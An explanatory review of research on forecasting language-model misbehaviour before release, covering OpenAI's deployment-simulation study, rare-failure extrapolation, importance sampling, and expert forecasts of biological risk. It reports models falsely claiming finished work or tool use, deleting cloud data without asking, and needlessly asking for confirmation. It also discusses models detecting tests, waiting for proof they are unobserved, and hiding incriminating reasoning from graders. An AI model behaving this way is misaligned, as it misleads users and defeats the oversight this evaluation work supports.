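The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 misbehaviours. Eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing facts, claiming to have finished work that the model had not done, and "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

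The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded large business customers, coding agents, software that connects to the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore don't cover some of the uses in which a model could do the most damage. They also cover only one reply per conversation, so they can't show how users would react to the new model's answers. However, simulating several replies made little difference in early trials.

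### How close the forecasts came

The main test used GPT-5.4. The table compares 10 of the 20 forecasts with the rates the grader later measured in real conversations, and with the rates for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
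| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
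| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate. The other five were all too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety forecast. The worst was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast.

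Williams and colleagues also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. Across the three models, the 60 forecasts correlated at 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10, an error of that size means a forecast of either 15 or 6.7.

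These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. Both models lied about tools dozens of times as often as they produced extremist content, and any forecast that reflects such differences will correlate strongly with the outcome. The correlation for the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts is about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast would have given 0.87. The median error is about 1.5 in both cases.

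The simulation was more successful at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. On this measure it was compared with OpenAI's existing tests, which use conversations chosen because earlier models had responded badly to them. Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the older tests in 7. The simulation's one error was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall of a third but the rate rose by two-thirds.

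Three of the older tests' six misses were for extremist content. No model had failed any of those test prompts, so the tests could not indicate a change in either direction. This is a weakness of tests that have become too easy, but it accounts for much of the gap between the older tests and the simulation. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the older tests in 7 of 10, a difference too small to show much. When smaller changes count as well, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

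### Was the simulation better than assuming no change?

Before seeing the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a simple rule, which is to forecast that every rate will stay where it was for the previous model. The results did not support it. They scored each forecast rate p against the real rate q with a proper scoring rule:

loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

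The simulation had the lower (better) loss for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher. If neither method were really better, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time.

Two forecasts accounted for most of the penalty. Fabricated facts occurred at 2.5 times the forecast rate, and calculator hacking at 21 times its forecast rate. The error on fabricated facts added nearly twice as much to the penalty as the error on calculator hacking, because fabricated facts were nine times as common and the penalty depends on how many events the forecast missed. This is a reasonable way to score overall accuracy, but in a safety argument, a developer could be badly wrong about something rare and serious and still get a good average.

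Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which made the simple rule hard to beat. The simulation's prediction was closer than the rule's for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI reasonably argues that the large changes matter most for a release decision, but this split favours the simulation, since the simple rule is bound to be wrong about any rate that changed a lot.

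Before release, a developer can rely only on forecasts to judge which rates will change. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts in the published figures differed from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those rates moved in the forecast direction. The other three, for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, rose even though the forecasts implied they would fall.

Some of this error comes from simulation biases that affect every model. A developer can cancel part of it by comparing simulations of the new and old models. OpenAI presents its more recent forecasts this way.

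### When the forecasts were made

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set, shown in the table, on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so they couldn't adjust the forecasts to fit the results. However, the second set came too late to inform the release decision.

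A second registered hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast rates better than the older tests. The table shows the results for both hypotheses at each stage. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the simulation had no real advantage. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Forecasts | Closer than assuming no change | Closer than the older tests |
|---|---|---|
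| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release but before anyone saw the outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with corrected data | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The last row differs from the second because the team corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change rule look worse than it was, and they had made an error in the calculation for the older tests. Both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison. Because the corrections came after the outcomes, Williams and colleagues say that the final result for the older tests should not count as confirmation, even though it is just under 0.05.

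The older tests were also at a disadvantage in this comparison because they don't produce rates for real use. The team had to convert their scores using a line fitted to only three earlier models for each kind of content. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 passed every test prompt and the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

In its public summary, OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered but does not mention that the team revised them after release. The forecasts made before release showed no clear advantage in either comparison.

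### Why the worst forecast failed

A simulation can predict the wrong rates because it differs from the live service or because users start asking for different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues took conversations from after GPT-5.4's release and replayed them with the same model. Any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. They also replayed GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the two replays to measure the effect of changes in what users asked.

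The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If it had matched the live service perfectly, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 rather than 21. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from the live service, which it says it has since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. A developer can also run the first of these checks on its current model before releasing the next one.

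Changes in use still limit how precise a forecast can be. The rate of the typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Some of that weekly variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments to the live system. A forecast therefore needs a fixed time window, which for GPT-5.4 was 7 to 21 days after release.

### Claiming that nothing new has appeared

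Forecasts for a fixed list of misbehaviours don't cover kinds that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues therefore registered a third hypothesis, that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 at or above a certain rate. This is a good model for other sub-predictions because it puts a number on the claim "we found nothing new".

The calculation starts from an audit of N real replies. The team assumed that the audit would notice any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. A type could then escape only if it happened to appear fewer than ten times in the sample. The team also assumed that there were at most ten new types, and accepted a 5% chance that any type above the threshold would escape. Dividing the 5% equally among ten types allows 0.5% for each. The threshold θ is therefore the rate at which

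P(fewer than 10 occurrences in N replies) = 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

With N at about 700,000, θ is 0.00286%, or roughly 1 in 35,000. A type that occurs at this rate should appear 20 times in the sample on average, and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. By the union bound, the chance that any of the ten types occurs at this rate but appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%, even if their occurrences are related.

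The audit found no new type of misbehaviour in the real conversations, which supports the hypothesis if the assumptions hold. The weakest assumption is that the audit never overlooks a type that appears ten times. The evidence for it is a retrospective test, in which the audit picked out calculator hacking from simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. That test covers only one misbehaviour, which was fairly common and already known to the team. If the audit instead had a 20% chance of failing to recognise a new type, however often it appeared, the chance of missing that type would be at least 20% rather than 0.5%, and a larger sample would not bring it below 20%.

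With 50 new types instead of ten, the bound on the chance of missing one rises from 5% to 25%. The result also assumes that the sampled replies are independent and representative, so it doesn't extend to coding agents or the other uses that the study left out. It also depends on how reviewers define a new type. If they split one misbehaviour into several narrow types, each could stay below ten occurrences. The team registered rules for this decision in advance.

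For a misbehaviour that never appears in the sample, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1 in 230,000. The registered threshold is nearly seven times higher because it allows for an audit that overlooks rarer types and covers ten types at once. In a service with a hundred million conversations a day, a new type just below the threshold could occur almost 3,000 times a day. To lower the threshold to one in a million with the same method, auditors would need about 20 million replies.

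### Do models notice the simulation?

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could undermine many sub-claims at once. Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that lead to it. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for any reasoning about how others might grade or monitor it.

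| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in ability tests |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The ordinary tests had obvious giveaways, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. In the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests, users were often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

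The results are strong evidence that replayed conversations don't look like tests to GPT-5.2, but they don't show that a model can't tell a replay from the original. A model could label 5% of each as tests and still pick out the replay if given the two side by side. Rates of test awareness were slightly lower in the simulation. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests the reason is that models are more likely to treat a conversation as a test when tools produce errors or files change unexpectedly.

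A model that misbehaves only when it is sure that nobody is testing it poses a deeper problem. The forum post *When can we trust model evaluations?* points out that such a model could assume by default that it is in a test, and wait for evidence that a tester couldn't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for any tester to factor. Until it had that evidence, the model would behave equally well in real conversations and in replays of them, so the forecasts would be accurate but useless as a warning about what it would do afterwards.

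### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Coding agent sessions are much harder to replay than chats. In a single session, an agent may take hundreds of steps in which it reads files, runs programs and contacts other computers. Many of those files will have changed by the time of the replay. The developer can't just run the new model on live systems, because it might do the damage that the forecast is meant to predict.

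OpenAI has another language model write the tools' responses. This simulator can look up what the tools returned in the original session and other past sessions. It can also run commands in a copy of the code as it was during the original session, and it has read-only access to network services.

To test how realistic the simulations were, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given the real ending of a session and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, where guessing would give 50%. The team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, so a judge with a different approach might find flaws that this one missed.

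As a basic check on the forecasts, the team replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, and the rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones. For GPT-5.5, the simulation forecast higher rates in most categories.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside auditors don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether auditors could use a public collection instead, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The collection, WildChat, contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of them with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with OpenAI's real rates for 19 misbehaviours.

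The correlation was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In Williams and colleagues' comparison of three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Tests with WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but an auditor could easily miss a doubling in a failure's rate.

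Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, although forecasts of how often models conceal their uncertainty became about three times worse. The forecasts were weakest for agentic behaviour, such as lying about tools or finished work, where errors were about 37 times as large as in other categories. WildChat has few conversations of this kind, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

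Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat conversations to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models were also ranked using Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for finding serious misalignment, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. The agreement is hard to interpret because both methods may be picking up common faults, such as made-up facts, more than the rare and serious ones that Petri is meant to find. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, and Sheahan and Carroll had no private data from the other companies to check the ranking against.

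### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts in the system cards for its new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that about 56 in 100,000 of the model's replies would break the company's rules on harassment. It described the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased.

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reported that nobody could fairly score the GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had changed too much. The new forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, was 8.6 in 100,000. The card reported no significant difference on harassment between Sol and a simulated GPT-5.5, so the new method probably gave GPT-5.5 a rate far below April's figure of 56.

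A developer has good reasons to improve its forecasting method, but it can't build a track record if every improvement makes the earlier forecasts impossible to score. The developer could keep the old grader and run it once more on real conversations after each release. OpenAI said it would prioritize scoring its forecasts in future cards.

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast that ChatGPT would produce about as much disallowed content as with GPT-5.5. It expected sexual content to rise by 40%, harmful replies about mental health to fall by roughly 40%, and false claims of finished work to fall by about 30%. OpenAI identified these changes with a test that can wrongly flag up to one in ten unchanged behaviours, and it didn't adjust for the number of comparisons, so some of the forecast changes may be noise.

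The card also includes a forecast that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI staff's coding sessions. These are actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real sessions with Sol, it saw increases similar in size to those forecast. This is some evidence that the method works for coding agents, but OpenAI published no figures for the comparison.

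In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave a more favourable forecast for the next model. In 54,218 replayed coding tasks, the grader flagged 34 seriously misaligned actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance, but Astra might look better than it is for other reasons.

Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Replayed tasks may therefore be less convincing to newer models than the GPT-5.2 results implied. But the awareness that the models expressed doesn't explain why Astra had fewer serious flags than Sol, because Astra still had about 57% fewer in the tasks where neither model expressed any.

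Astra may also have received fewer flags partly because its written reasoning revealed less, and this explanation is harder to rule out. The grader looks for misalignment in that reasoning, and the card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Scoring the forecast on real coding sessions with the same grader would not settle the question, because any misalignment the grader missed would make both the forecast and the measured outcome too low.

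## Can rare failures be forecast from tests too small to show them?

A test can show how close a model came to failing even if it never failed, and researchers have used this to forecast rarer failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used tests of 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. But in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), Schwarzer and Niekum tried the same method on real users' prompts, and its forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

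### How close a query comes to failure

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get many safe answers and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing its words partly at random, 74% got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this test, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

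Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the bad output its elicitation probability. Queries with chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion will probably both pass a single test, but the first came much closer to failing. To put such different probabilities on a manageable scale, they turn each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The next step uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the share of values above a high level falls off roughly exponentially, so the logarithm of that share follows a straight line:

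ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. The riskiest of n queries should have roughly the score that one query in n exceeds, so they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). (The paper prints a minus sign before b, but its previous line implies a plus.)

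Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. On the fitted line, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. The scores at those two points are −2.63 and −2.22, so a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.51, so the forecast score is −1.41 and the forecast probability is about 1 in 60.

| Number of queries | Forecast chance of a bad answer from the riskiest one |
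|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

With one answer per query, the test would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of showing a bad answer. Over 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one bad answer is roughly 1 in 10. This is higher than the chance for the riskiest query alone because many slightly less risky queries add to it.

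### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They calculated the chance that each of four Claude models would answer with a particular harmful sentence or keyword. The table compares their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An error of 20 means forecasts were off by a factor of 20 on average, on a logarithmic scale.

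| Forecast | Average error, line through the highest scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one bad answer | 19 times | 330 times |

The 86% figure comes from one favourable combination of sizes. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of 47, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Some of these misses concern probabilities so small that the exact value hardly matters. Larger tests reduced the average error, from a factor of about 105 with 100 test queries to 22 with 1,000.

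Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake. A developer can't treat these forecasts as upper limits, because 34% of them were too low, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

A model can give the same dangerous information in many ways, so the chance that it produces one fixed sentence is only a proxy for the chance of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a query in the larger set did, the method predicted that the larger set would contain such a query 75% of the time.

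They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, using 100,000 sets of instructions for the model. The forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points for questions where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

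### When the test misses a kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and counted an answer as a failure if it began with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast that extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

They trace the errors to several causes. Noise in the highest test scores tends to make the forecast too high. If the true curve bends away from the line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the test lacks a rare and dangerous kind of query, the forecast will be too low.

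In the invented example, suppose one query in 10,000 uses a new trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, in which case the developer would still forecast a worst case of 1 in 60. But 100,000 queries would contain about ten of them, and at least one would almost certainly succeed.

Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic from the same instructions, so their test and deployment sets probably contained the same few kinds of query. This may explain why their forecasts were more often too high than too low. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, similarly suggest that the straight line may reflect the mix of prompts in a dataset more than the model's behaviour.

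Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases fall closer to the line. For one small model, this reduced the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and barely changed the model otherwise. Such training can also make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one run without protection against this, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance that the model would reveal a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

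### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling avoids extrapolating from near misses. A researcher deliberately samples from a distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure less weight according to how much more likely the change made it. With k samples x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is

P(failure) ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, p is the sample's probability under normal conditions, and q is its probability under the altered ones. Suppose an altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each such answer is 100,000 times less likely from the original. If 50 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, the estimate for the original is 0.1 × 1/100,000, or one in a million. The researcher would need about 50 million ordinary samples to expect as many harmful answers.

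Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such forecasts in cases where they could measure the true rates. They gave tiny models random inputs and estimated how often a particular token (a word or part of one) would be the model's top choice. They used 4.3 billion samples to measure the true rates, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

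Two of their methods search for inputs that make the chosen token more likely. One changes each part of the input separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs. Two further methods extrapolate from ordinary samples. The better one splits the model's internal state for each input into two components, then pairs every first component with every second one, treating the two as independent. This turns 65,000 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

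The table gives the average penalty for each method, where lower is better. A perfect estimate scores zero, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation from a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation from recombined states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
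| Importance sampling, separate changes | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still rough. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the scores also make the methods look more accurate than they are. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no example and returned an estimate of zero, which would make the penalty infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates using the true rates, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu devised a score that handles zeros and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. With a heavy penalty, a method that tended to overestimate could beat a less biased one, so the best method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a rate than to overestimate it.

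Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to a model's full answers to a fixed request. They made a less safe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that weakens its tendency to refuse. To keep this version close to the original, they adjusted the pattern's strength, blended the two models' word choices, and could also let the original finish an answer the altered version had begun. The results matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

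The researchers checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per request. By the rule of three, 10,000 answers with no harmful ones only put the rate below about 3 in 10,000, so this check can't confirm the estimates that were far lower. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, but the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when the next user words the same request differently.

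Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries, and the forecasts were close. They randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into two sets. This made the test easy, because rewordings of the same request could be in both sets and the second set was only about twice as large as the first.

### Reaching rarer events

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model to produce the rare event, while limiting how far the copy departs from the original. Training requires no examples of the event. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. In one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. With the small model GPT-2,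 95% of repeated estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

This is much more efficient, but many of the events were simple, such as the appearance of particular tokens, because the researchers had to know the true probability. The largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters. The method can also miss some of the ways an event can happen. If the altered copy rarely produces a kind of failure that the original does produce, most estimates will be too low and an occasional one will be far too high.

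Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a version of it that no longer refuses requests, measure how often the blends comply, and extrapolate the trend to the original model. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to identify which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. This result tests how well the method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates each request's compliance rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no altered model and concentrates sampling on partly written answers that look likely to end in the rare event.

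*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier methods, including those of Jones, Wu and Angell, offer no guarantee of accuracy. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures could itself be dangerous. This risk is much greater for an agent that can act on real computer systems than for a model that only produces offensive words.

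### What the forecasts assume

All these methods need a realistic set of queries, or a realistic choice of request. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may put models to new uses. The worst failures may well come from such changes, for example when an agent first gets control of a system that didn't exist during testing. Two sets of queries can also differ only slightly overall but greatly among their rarest queries. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew test queries only from the mildest family of attacks on the password, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled.

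Extrapolation also assumes that near misses get steadily closer to failure as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues checked this for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would be a million-fold jump. A model that behaves well until it sees a particular signal may produce no near misses at all. Importance sampling would then have to find the signal, which could be practically impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate by treating the codes as random. This is why they remain interested in methods that use a model's internal state, even though those methods have produced weaker results so far.

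Forecasting rare failures also requires a way to recognise them. A keyword search or an automated judge may be enough to catch an openly harmful answer, but an attacker can split a plan into requests that each look harmless. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that the judge fails to detect. They tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, so their results don't cover an agent that causes harm through steps that each look acceptable.

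### From bad outputs to a catastrophe

Even a perfect forecast of bad outputs would not give the probability of a catastrophe. Let N be the number of conversations in a year, r the share that produce a bad output, and c the chance that one such output leads to a catastrophe. If the outputs are independent and equally dangerous, then

P(catastrophe in a year) = 1 − (1 − c)^(N × r)

If a service has 100 million conversations a day and one in a million produces a bad output, the service produces 36,500 bad outputs a year. The answer then depends on c.

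| Chance that one bad output leads to a catastrophe | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 270,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,700 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 31% |

None of the methods above estimates c, which depends on events outside the model. For great harm to occur, the output has to be correct and reach someone who wants to cause such harm. That person needs the skill and resources to use the output, and has to succeed before anyone intervenes. A developer might therefore forecast r to within a factor of ten and still have no good reason to choose one row of the table over another.

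The outputs also aren't independent or equally dangerous. An attacker who finds a query that works one time in 60 can send it 300 times and have a better than 99% chance of at least one success, unless the developer notices. If 99 of every 100 bad outputs go to curious users and one goes to a capable attacker, a filter that stops only the curious users would cut the rate of bad outputs by 99% but leave the risk of catastrophe almost unchanged.

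## Have forecasts about dangerous capabilities come true?

Experts have tried to estimate how AI changes the risk of a biological catastrophe, and two of their predictions can now be checked. AI models matched expert virologists on a written test years earlier than predicted, but they helped beginners in a laboratory much less than predicted.

### From a test score to the risk of an epidemic

In 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The participants then estimated the risk again for each of 13 hypothetical results from tests of AI models in early 2026. The median expert put it at 1.5% if a model matched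 the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems in experiments.

Most participants didn't expect a model to match the top team's score on the test until after 2030. The institute ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025.

A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if a model reaches the score must also put the chance of a model reaching it in time at no more than 20% (0.3/1.5). Once a model does reach it, the forecaster should raise the overall estimate to 1.5%. Group medians don't have to follow these rules exactly, because the median for each question may come from a different person.

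There is little sign that experts in general made this revision. In a survey that began after August 2025, months after o3 reached the score, a panel of experts and superforecasters gave a median of 0.3% for almost the same event. The two panels were different, so the gap doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves, but it casts doubt on the 1.5%. People asked to imagine a model beating virologists by early 2026 may picture AI advancing quickly in every way, but the score looks like one more benchmark result when it arrives without those other advances.

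The experts also expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safety training and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### What beginners achieved in a laboratory

A written test doesn't show whether a model can help someone do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble steps in making a virus, using low-risk materials. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic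 and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives the median forecasts.

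| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, all participants | 12% | 27% |
| Forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts for the AI group were clearly too high. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 1 in 280. The forecast for the other group may have been about right, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

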